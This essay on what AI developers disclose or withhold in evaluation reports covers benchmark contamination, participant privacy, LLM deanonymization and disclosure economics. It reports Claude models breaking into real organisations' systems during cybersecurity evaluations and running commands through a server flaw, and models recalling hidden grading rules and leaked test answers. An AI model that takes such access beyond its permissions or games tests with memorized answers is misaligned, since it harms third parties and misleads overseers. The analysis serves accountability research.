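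Their lock example shows what can happen when a flaw has no cheap repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. A burglar could use the method at once, but the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

The invented evaluation record contains both kinds of information. The wording that defeats the filter is like a software flaw, so it makes sense to publish it once the affected developers have fixed their filters. No fix will make the virologists' answers safe to publish, because they are like knowledge about a pathogen.

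Defenders against biological attacks, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA, often need a warning more than they need details of the method. This is a good reason to publish the main result even when the rest of the record stays private.

### How published tests lose their value

The damage publication does to tests is easier to study, because a model that has memorized a test often shows signs of it. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, which can include test questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it may let a model recall an answer it would otherwise have to work out.

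Many developers try to remove test questions from their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, has separate sections on doing this for initial training and for later reinforcement learning. But according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), removing exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases, pieces of solutions and online discussions can still point a model to the answer.

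*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of contamination. Its researchers gave four publicly available models a few solved examples from a test and one new question, then let them keep writing after they had answered it. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of the questions in HumanEval, a programming test, in full and with the reference answers. It also repeated a spelling mistake from the original.

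The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This calculation exaggerates the effect of the detected leaks, since a model might have solved some of those questions without having memorized them. But it misses any question a model had memorized imperfectly.

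*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that difficult questions are less likely to appear in training data because specialists write them in controlled settings and they circulate less widely. That protection is limited once a test is public. ERNIE, for example, reproduced 34.6 percent of GPQA-Main, a set of very hard science questions.

Models can also learn rules that evaluators meant to hide. One programming task asked an AI agent to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach but did not specify how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges from the hidden grading test. An automated check found signs of such hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

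### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding tests, lost its value in 2026. Its 500 programming problems come from public software projects, where anyone can read the original solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to question three others about the problems in up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems.

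Memorization seems to have helped models solve problems that were otherwise almost impossible. In one case, the grading test required a setting that the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version added this setting. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, though it did not estimate how much this raised their scores. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

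The same audit showed an advantage of public questions, because it found faults that three experts had missed when they reviewed every problem before the test's release. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the faulty problems rejected correct solutions. Even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16 percent of the full test would be faulty.

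OpenAI then recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI could check them because it had the tasks, the grading tests and the reference solutions. Independent experts would need the same access to check a secret biology test.

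Contamination makes a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge. This at least leads developers to be cautious, but staff might also dismiss a real warning as memorization. On a test of safeguards, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, because a model trained on published attack prompts may refuse those prompts and still answer new ones.

For a biology test, contamination could also increase the danger. A model that memorizes 400 correct diagnoses of failed virus experiments can repeat them to its users. Even if the developer excludes such material, other people can add it later. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes this point about biological data in general. In that article, Pannu supports access for legitimate researchers but opposes posting risky data where nobody can track who downloads it.

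### Restricted test sets

Some organisations share test questions only with people who have a reason to use them. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It contains 322 questions about practical laboratory work, and 57 expert virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, about half of o3's score.

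Several developers have tested their models on the virology test even though its answers are not public. Published questions can spoil the human comparison as well as the model's score, and restrictions can protect a study of people from this. Zhang and colleagues used the virology test and two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench. A few of their participants found questions from the public tests posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. They reported no similar problem with the virology test.

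Restricting access to a test prevents most outsiders from checking it. The low expert average on the virology questions is partly due to strict scoring, which requires a person to find every correct answer, but it might also mean that the questions are very difficult or that some answers in the answer key are wrong. A restricted test can still leak through normal use, since any question sent to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers.

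For tests on harmless subjects, OpenAI suggests the simpler precautions of putting the files behind a password or including a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that helps developers find the files and keep them out of training data. But a canary string doesn't work if a developer ignores it or someone copies the questions without it. Neither precaution is enough for hazardous biology, because anyone with the password could still misuse the answers.

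### Which details to withhold

The evidence supports different choices for different parts of the record:

| Part of the record | Could publication help an attacker? | Could it spoil the test? | Basis for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scores, method in outline and conclusion | Little, apart from drawing attention | No | Weak, except for an unusually alarming result |
| Detailed threat model | Plausibly, by showing where attacks fail | Slightly | Judgement |
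| Questions without answers | Possibly, if they reveal useful steps | Yes | Good evidence of contamination; judgement about misuse |
| Answer key | Plausibly, especially where models make mistakes | Yes | Good evidence of contamination; judgement about misuse |
| Elicitation methods | Plausibly, for working prompts and tools | Sometimes | Judgement |
| Transcripts | Depends on the answers they contain | Yes, if they include the questions | Partly evidence, partly judgement |
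| Working attack on an unrepaired filter | Yes, directly | Yes, if the attack is part of a future test | Strong reasoning, but only until the repair |

Test integrity is therefore the best-supported reason for keeping questions and answers private. But it does not justify hiding the questions from an independent reviewer, and it no longer applies once the developer retires the test. A developer that wants to keep a biology answer key secret after that has to rely on the risk of misuse, which researchers have not measured.

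The risk may be large even though it has not been measured. A single successful misuse, however rare, could kill many people, and a developer cannot withdraw an answer key after publishing it. Withholding hazardous answers therefore seems reasonable, but withholding margins of error or the hours spent on elicitation does not.

Researchers could measure how much published detail helps novices by giving two groups the same AI models and the same harmless laboratory task, and giving one group an expert answer key as well. In the novice trial, the success rate for growing cells with AI was about 69 percent. If the answer key raised that rate to 82 percent, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A third group could receive a redacted report, to show how much of the benefit comes from the details that developers want to remove.

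In a cheaper study, experts could search online for each answer before publication and ask several public models for it, with the models' normal safeguards on. This would separate answers that anyone can already get from those that only the test provides, but it would not show how often an answer leads to harm.

Test makers could study contamination with even less effort by publishing a randomly chosen half of the questions on a harmless subject and keeping the rest private. If later models did much better on the published half, the gap would show how much publication had raised their scores.

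## Personal data in evaluation records

The developer had promised the twelve virologists anonymity, and publishing their individual scores could embarrass a professor who did worse than a chatbot. Publishing the scores would not help anyone grow a virus or make the test less valid.

Evaluation records contain data about many people. Developers sample users' conversations to see how a model behaves in ordinary use, and those conversations can include details of users' illnesses and marriages. Contractors produce transcripts when they rate a model's answers or attack its safeguards. Records of an outside reviewer's interviews may include employees' criticism of their managers. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, its transcript can include data it copied from them.

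People whose data appears in evaluation records have agreed to different things. A trial participant usually signs a consent form and a contractor accepts the terms of a job, but the owner of a hacked server hasn't agreed to anything. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by the four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Notification lets victims protect themselves but doesn't give the developer permission to publish their data. A hacked company may also prefer to stay anonymous. European data protection law protects people, not companies, so the company's better argument for anonymity is security, at least until it has repaired the flaw.

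### Finding a person without a name

Suppose the developer in the invented biology test publishes the virologists' scores without their names. Each line still gives a specialty, the country of the person's doctorate and their years of experience. One of the twelve once told a colleague that she had taken part, and the colleague looks for her score:

| What the colleague knows about her | Virologists who still match |
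|---|---|
| She took part | 12 |
| She works on poxviruses | 4 |
| She took her doctorate in Canada | 2 |
| She has more than 20 years' experience | 1 |

The only remaining line shows a score of 28 percent. None of the three details is secret, and her university probably lists them all on its website.

To identify a virologist in the records, a stranger who didn't know that she had taken part would have to search among virologists everywhere. The effort required used to protect people, but AI agents can now do much of the work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify users of the forum Hacker News and participants in a set of published interviews with high precision, which would take a human investigator hours. Older attacks, such as a well-known one on Netflix customers' film ratings, needed structured data,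 but language models can work from ordinary text.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned a published work. For six of them, an AI model with web search found the work. Some of these works were theses, which have one author and therefore identify the interviewee. Others had several authors and only narrowed the search. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

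Li checked the matches by comparing the interviews with the publications. In several cases, the scientist had revealed some of the identifying details only when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. *AgentDoxx* (2026) later covered all 1,250 interviews and found a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them (9.9 percent) in a first pass. These candidates were unconfirmed, so the share correctly identified may be lower.

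Some of the scientists had criticized colleagues or doubted their own technical skills. When Li warned Anthropic, the company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent matters, but the script for the general workforce interviews included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". People who heard that could reasonably have expected more protection than they got. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description, but by 8 January 2026 it had not withdrawn the interviews or asked participants for consent again, as Li had suggested.

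The risk of identification can also grow when participants later publish their work. Li found one interview about a project that was probably still under review, and the scientist will be easier to identify once the paper appears. OpenAI's collection of 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics carries the same risk. If the questions leaked, anyone could wait for the academics to publish and then work out who had supplied which result.

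### Averages and added noise

The simplest protection is aggregation, which means publishing figures for a group instead of for each person. The developer can publish the virologists' average of 45 percent and withhold the twelve individual scores. But comparing two averages can reveal one person's score. Suppose one virologist withdraws, and the developer updates the average from 45.0 to 46.5 percent. The twelve original scores total about 540 and the remaining eleven total about 511.5, so the person who left must have scored 28 or 29 percent. Rounding both averages to whole numbers would have prevented this.

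A minimum group size is a rule against publishing figures for small groups, for example those with fewer than five people. Under that minimum, the developer would have to drop the average for the four poxvirus specialists. It would also have to drop the average for the other eight, because a reader could use that and the overall average to work out the specialists' average. The rule doesn't help when everyone in a group has the same result. Anyone who reads that all five members of a group failed knows how each of them did.

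Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A program adds random noise to a figure before publication, so that the result depends very little on any one person. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's entry. A method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, changing one person's score can make any published result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

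This guarantee makes the published average much less accurate when the group is small. Scores run from 0 to 100, so one virologist can change the average of twelve by up to 100/12, or 8.3 points. With ε = 1, the standard method (Laplace noise) would add an average error of 8.3 points, up or down. The error would exceed 25 points one time in 20. About one time in 15, the published human average would rise from 45 to above 62, and the model would appear to have scored lower than the experts when it had scored higher.

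With 1,200 virologists, the same method would keep the error within a quarter of a point 95 percent of the time. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about many users much better than a human baseline of twelve people, for which a rounded average makes more sense. Developers also have to limit how many figures they publish about the same people, because the ε of each figure adds to the total privacy loss.

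### Sending the analysis to the data

Some questions can't be answered without the individual records. A statistician might want to know whether the virologists who scored badly had less time than the others. Under controlled access, the records stay on the developer's computers. The statistician gets invented data with the same columns, uses it to write the analysis code, and submits the code. Someone checks the code, runs it on the real records, and checks the result for figures that might expose a person before releasing it.

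OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in a pilot with the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and technology companies against extremist content online. Outside researchers studied recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion without receiving users' records. OpenMined also ran a pilot with the UK's AI Security Institute on testing advanced models. In such tests, the developer wants to keep its model confidential and the institute wants the same for its questions.

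A company that checks the code can also turn down questions it finds awkward. The European Union's Digital Services Act limits this power for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want non-public data about systemic risks apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and explain how they will protect the data. If the regulator approves, the company has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, such as trade secrets.

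Privacy is not one of those grounds, because the regulator protects it by setting conditions for the researcher. The same approach would suit AI evaluations, which this part of the law does not generally cover. A developer worried about the virologists' privacy could ask for stricter conditions but could not refuse for that reason.

Controlled access works best for numerical results, because a checker can see at once that a table contains a group of only two people, but has to read a quoted conversation closely to decide whether it identifies anyone.

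### The 133 million contractor exchanges

Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, a flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic therefore had no list of suspicious conversations and had to review the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. Reading everything manually would have taken one person more than 1,000 working years, at one minute per exchange, and would have exposed every contractor's conversations to Anthropic's staff.

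| | Number |
|---|---|
| People with access | About 50,000 |
| Exchanges | About 133 million |
| Transcripts that Claude flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Flagged, from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Flagged, from deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Flagged, from neither | 62 |
| Transcripts that staff read | 92 |

The staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

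Readers can check that these numbers are consistent with one another. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the same counts, but it relies on the same company report, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Readers cannot calculate what share of conversations Claude flagged, because the total is a number of exchanges, and a single transcript can contain many exchanges.

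They also cannot tell how many dangerous conversations Claude missed. If it caught 80 percent of conversations like the 62, it missed about 15. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would not settle this. If staff read 3,000 out of 20 million and found nothing, there could still be as many as 20,000 dangerous ones. A better test would be to plant a few hundred invented dangerous conversations among the real ones and count how many Claude finds.

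Anthropic has some evidence of this kind for a different search. After discovering its fourth hacking incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again. The search could have missed them, so this was a real test, but four cases are too few to estimate its miss rate reliably.

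The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the contractor review. In a footnote quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, for instance in red-teaming. An attacker working there would have had a good excuse to ask about biological weapons. If the 30 randomly selected transcripts came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, staff left 348 unread. A random sample of 30 would have missed every clearly concerning transcript about one time in 20, even if there had been 34 of them among the 378. One person could have read the remaining transcripts in about 60 hours, at ten minutes each.

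Privacy is a good reason not to publish the transcripts but a poor reason for stopping at 30, since Anthropic's staff had already read other contractors' conversations. Controlled access could let an outside team analyze the transcripts without publication. The team could send in its own screening program and planted examples, and take away only the miss rate and the number of suspicious conversations.

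METR's latest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), does not fill this gap. It relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and assesses a different section from the one on biological weapons.

### Privacy or embarrassment

A developer can publish most of what matters about a failure without personal data. Anthropic, for example, described a second incident on the contractor platforms without naming the contractors. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

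Anthropic could add several figures about the larger review in the same way, such as the number of conversations, the screening model's miss rate and the number of people behind the 62 unexplained transcripts. None of these figures would identify anyone. The number of people would help because one transcript each from 62 curious contractors would be less worrying than 62 from the same contractor.

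Privacy is harder to protect when a finding comes from a few people whose managers know them. METR privately interviewed one Anthropic employee before publishing its 2025 review. If that employee had contradicted the company, METR could hardly have said so without revealing who it was. Interviewing six employees and reporting only what at least three of them said would have made each of them somewhat harder to identify. Reporting the number of dissenting staff, as requested in the STREAM standard, carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because managers on a team of eight may guess who objected.

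Privacy is a questionable reason to withhold a date, a duration or a large total, or to withhold anything when doing so protects only a company. It is also a weak reason if the affected person wants the finding published. Developers should therefore ask that person before citing their privacy, unless asking would put someone at risk.

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave only misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for redaction, but its current policy includes privacy. An incident was completely redacted from the August report. If privacy was the reason, removing names and identifying details would normally have been enough.

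## Why silence does not show whether a test was run

Anthropic marked the incident it cut from its August risk report, so readers at least know something is missing. When a company leaves out a whole test without saying so, readers have only its silence to interpret. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when a buyer can treat a seller's silence as an admission, but their conclusion depends on conditions that AI developers rarely meet.

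### How silence can expose a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, buyers know that the seller knows, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. A buyer who sees a box without a label should assume it is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer should take a label promising at least six apples to mean exactly six.

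Safety tests could work in the same way. Suppose four developers test their models and score 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the safest. If all four stay silent, customers assume each model is average, or 2.5. The developers with a 3 and a 4 therefore gain by publishing. Customers then know that a silent developer has a 1 or a 2 and expect 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score from that silence. Economists call this unraveling.

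The proof rests on one inequality. Let pᵢ be the price a buyer would pay for a product known to have quality i, and let p(D) be the price after the seller makes a statement D. A seller can always reveal the exact quality and receive pᵢ, so a seller of quality i will choose D only if

p(D) ≥ pᵢ.

If sellers of different qualities all make the same statement, a buyer cannot tell them apart and pays a price between the lowest and the highest. The best seller could get more by revealing everything, so it does. The next best seller then does the same for the same reason, and this continues until only one quality remains in the group.

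Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. A developer writing a model report is in much the same position, since it has run many tests and chooses which to describe. Milgrom's buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

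If these models described the AI industry, a law against lying would be enough. In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against fraud, because sellers disclose voluntarily. On this argument, California could have limited SB 53 to its ban on materially false statements and waited for developers to volunteer their results.

The argument works only if buyers can easily check a statement after the sale, as they can check a stated number of apples by counting them. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. The statement "Our model poses low risk" is closer to the doctor's claim than to a count of apples.

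Milgrom's result depends on two further conditions. Communication must have no downside, but publishing an answer key does harm if it helps someone grow a virus. The buyer must also be able to tell when the seller is withholding information, which a customer can't do without knowing what tests the developer ran.

### When the seller may know nothing

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone knows the seller is informed. In his model, a company's manager may or may not have news about the company, and investors cannot tell which. A manager with good news announces it, while one with bad news keeps quiet and looks the same as one with nothing to announce. Investors therefore lower their opinion of every silent company somewhat, but not as far as the worst news would justify.

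*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same argument about a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and says nothing about a bad one, so buyers slightly overrate the bad product. Even perfectly rational buyers may never learn everything the seller knows.

AI developers often have innocent reasons for silence. A company may never have thought of a particular danger, or it may have run a test and been unable to interpret the result. The more common such cases are, the easier it is for a company to hide a bad result by saying nothing. An honest developer with nothing to report therefore falls under the same suspicion as one that is hiding something.

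### How much silence should worry a reader

Suppose 1,000 developers each release a model, and 200 of the models are dangerous in a particular way. The test for this danger is always right. Developers decide whether to run it with no hint of the result, and they publish only reassuring results.

If 80 percent of developers run the test, they test 160 of the 200 dangerous models and 640 of the 800 safe ones. They publish the 640 reassuring results. The other 360 developers are silent, 160 because they are hiding a bad result and 200 because they never ran the test. Of the 200 untested models, 40 are dangerous. The probability that a silent developer has a dangerous model is therefore (160 + 40) / 360, or 56 percent.

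In general, if p is the share of dangerous models and t is the share of developers who test,

P(dangerous | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − t)).

| Developers who run the test | Silent developers | Silent developers with a dangerous model | Probability of danger after silence | Probability that a silent developer ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 200 | 200 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
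| 80 percent | 360 | 200 | 56 percent | 44 percent |
| 20 percent | 840 | 200 | 24 percent | 5 percent |

The first row is Grossman's case, in which silence is equivalent to admitting a bad result. In the last row, silence raises the probability of danger only from 20 to 24 percent. Two careful readers who find no result for the test in the same model report could put that probability at 56 and 24 percent because they disagree about how common testing is, and they could not settle that disagreement from the report alone.

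Even in the middle row, a silent developer is slightly more likely to have skipped the test than to be hiding its result, so accusing every silent developer of a cover-up would be wrong more than half the time.

The starting probability also matters. If only 2 percent of models were dangerous and 80 percent of developers tested, silence would raise the probability that a developer's model is dangerous to about 9 percent. When a danger is rare, most silent developers have a safe model even if testing is common.

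### What drug companies left unpublished

Real companies do publish some bad results, but drug companies came close to behaving like the invented ones. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared reviews of antidepressant trials by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, with medical journal articles on the same trials. The comparison covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. The table uses the breakdown in *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*.

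| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, 94 percent of which appeared positive. The FDA judged 51 percent of all the trials to be positive. *Reporting bias in medical research* also reports that publication increased the drugs' apparent effect by 32 percent overall.

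Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had gone badly. Anyone who knew a company had run a trial and not published it could have guessed the result with 96 percent accuracy, but doctors usually didn't know the trial existed. Turner and his colleagues could count the unpublished trials because companies must register any trial they intend to use for FDA approval, so the agency has a record even if the result is never published.

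Doctors could not have corrected for the problem by discounting all antidepressant research equally, because it varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67 percent for bupropion. The drugs' effects were between 10 and 41 percent smaller in the FDA's data than in the published articles.

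Published results can also mislead the doctor. In Turner's data, 11 of the 48 apparently positive trials (23 percent) had not been positive in the FDA's view. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* later extended the comparison to 105 trials and found ten such cases by its own classification. In these cases, the articles had left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the trial's main outcome with a secondary one. The invented example is therefore too generous in treating every published result as reliable.

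The comparison shows how many trials are missing, but not why each one is missing. Researchers may never have written up some disappointing results, and journals may have rejected others, but the pattern misleads doctors in either case.

The public has no list of AI evaluations comparable to the FDA's list of drug trials, so nobody outside AI companies can calculate how selectively those companies publish. They may be more candid than drug companies were, or less candid.

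### What a notice adds, and what it gives away

A reader who sees a notice of withholding learns that a test took place. The earlier case, in which 80 percent of developers test, can illustrate how useful this is if developers now also withhold a quarter of their reassuring results for good reasons, for example because publication would spoil the test. They then publish 480 reassuring results and withhold 160, along with the 160 bad ones.

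Without notices, 520 developers are silent and 200 of them have dangerous models, which makes the probability of danger 38 percent. Now suppose every silent developer has to state truthfully whether it ran the test:

| What the developer tells the public | Developers | With a dangerous model | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring result | 480 | 0 | 0 percent |
| Test run, result withheld | 320 | 160 | 50 percent |
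| Test not run | 200 | 40 | 20 percent |

The notice splits the 38 percent into a group that deserves more suspicion and a group about which nobody has learned anything. It also means that readers no longer have to guess how common testing is. If w is the share of reassuring results that developers withhold, then after a notice

P(dangerous | run but withheld) = p / (p + (1 − p)w).

The result does not depend on the testing rate t, but readers still have to estimate w, which depends on how often companies withhold favorable results. Antidepressant makers left only one of 38 positive trials unpublished. At that rate, the 50 percent in the table would rise to 90 percent.

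The same formula shows how a notice can reveal part of the secret. A developer might withhold a dangerous result for fear of attracting attackers to the model. If it admits that it ran the test, attackers can infer that the chance of danger is 50 percent instead of 38. The notice would reveal the danger with certainty if developers never withheld reassuring results. Withholding all of them would keep the notice from revealing anything, but the public would then never see a reassuring result.

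When access to a finding depends on the result, as it does under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the restriction leaks information about the result in the same way. Keeping the elicitation methods private still protects the prompts and tools, but it no longer hides that the model is strong.

The leak matters only if the conclusion itself is secret. Once the developer in the hypothetical biology test has announced that its model has expert-level skill, a blacked-out answer key reveals nothing more about how well the model did. A developer can also avoid the problem by withholding the same item after every test, whatever the score. Both options are harder for a company that wants to hide that it has found a danger at all.

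Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, includes a real notice that details have been withheld. It describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says it does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and that it gives less detail about each case for the same reason.

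Readers therefore know what kind of information is missing and why. Attackers also learn from Anthropic's disclosure that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States, and that in some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. This probably does little harm, because the details are vague and Anthropic had already notified every agency involved. Publishing them before the agencies knew would have helped attackers more.

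### Why developers may prefer not to know

Mandatory notices can weaken a developer's reason to test. In this example, a developer has not yet decided whether to test its model, and customers judge it by the same probabilities as in the last example.

Without notices, a developer that skips the test is one of 520 silent companies, and readers put the probability that its model is dangerous at 38 percent. If it runs the test, it has a 60 percent chance of publishing a reassuring result, which brings that probability down to zero. Otherwise it stays silent and readers again assume 38 percent. On average, testing reduces the perceived probability of danger from 38 to 15 percent. Testing looks worthwhile to the developer because, if the result is bad, it can stay silent and readers can't tell its model from the untested ones.

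With notices, readers assume 20 percent if the developer skips the test. If it runs the test, there is a 60 percent chance that they assume zero and a 40 percent chance that they assume 50 percent, which also averages 20 percent. Testing no longer gives the developer an advantage, but it still takes money and weeks of work. A rule designed to expose hidden results can therefore discourage testing and reduce the number of results.

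How strongly this affects developers depends on how customers and regulators treat untested models. If they accept any model whose estimated probability of danger is below 30 percent, an untested model always passes, so testing can only hurt the developer commercially. If the limit is 10 percent, an untested model never passes, and the developer has to test it to sell it. Notices stating whether a test was run therefore work much better when reporting "not run" has consequences.

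Legal duties that depend on what a company knows can have a similar effect. Two rules in SB 53 give a developer little reason to look for problems. A developer that never assesses the risk from internal use has no summary to send, and the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it.

"Not run" is not always neutral, either. The 20 percent figure assumes that developers skip tests without any hint of the result, but staff who use a model every day may have a good idea of what it can do. If they tend to skip the tests they expect to go badly, so that 80 of the 200 untested models are dangerous instead of 40, the probability of danger after "not run" is 40 percent.

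A developer can also run a weak test, which lets it truthfully report that it tested the model and gives it a better chance of a result it can publish. If the test in the example missed a quarter of the dangerous models, about 6 percent of the published reassurances would be about dangerous models. Readers can't detect this from a notice that a test took place, because they still don't know how much effort went into elicitation.

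### The 141,006 runs

A company can also say that it looked for a problem and report a number, but the number is useful only if readers know what the search covered. An exchange between Anthropic and a member of Congress showed this in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported a review of 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". In three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

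Anthropic had begun the review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The earliest incidents it found dated from April. For about three months, then, Anthropic was silent about the break-ins because it had not found them, a possibility that the invented example leaves out. It was in the position of Dye's uninformed manager, except that it had run the evaluations and already had the transcripts that recorded the break-ins.

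On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent Anthropic questions about the incidents. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of them. The unanswered questions included which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

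These details can change what the number means:

- **Period.** Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025. If the review had covered only the months since April 2026, finding no earlier incidents would mean nothing, because nobody had looked for them.
- **Models.** Four of the six runs involved the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. If that model accounted for only 4,000 of the runs (an invented figure), its rate would be one in 1,000.
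- **Types of evaluation.** A run in a properly sealed environment could not have led to this kind of break-in, so including it makes the rate look lower. If only 600 of the runs had a working internet connection, also an invented figure, six of them would be 1 percent.

A week after Casar's second letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which answered his question about other incidents. It happened in January, before the other three, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic now described the original set as transcripts in which "we believed" Claude could have obtained internet access. The July wording didn't include "we believed" and could easily be read as covering every such run, though the company had said then that its account reflected its current understanding and that it would update it.

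Anthropic described the coverage of its later, much larger search in more detail. The search included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and environments used to train models. Anthropic reported finding no other cases "of similar or worse severity".

That last phrase also helps define what the search covered. The October report described further unintended actions on outside websites, which Anthropic considers significantly less severe than the break-ins. The two statements are compatible, but the October report would have surprised a reader who remembered only that the search had found "no other cases."

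Anthropic could say what such a search covered without exposing any victim. To take an invented example, it could write that it had searched every stored cybersecurity run from February 2025 to July 2026, that 2,300 of those runs had a working internet connection, and that it had counted only unauthorized access to outside systems. It could add that it had deleted the logs for two months of 2025. Readers would then know that the lack of reported incidents for those months was not evidence that none had occurred.

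## How withholding can be made visible and checkable

Even if Anthropic had stated exactly which runs it searched, readers would have had to trust the statement. Several methods reduce the need for trust, though a determined developer can cheat on all of them. The simplest show where text is missing. Stronger ones record a plan or result in a form that the developer cannot later change unnoticed.

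### Marked redactions and the Vaughn index

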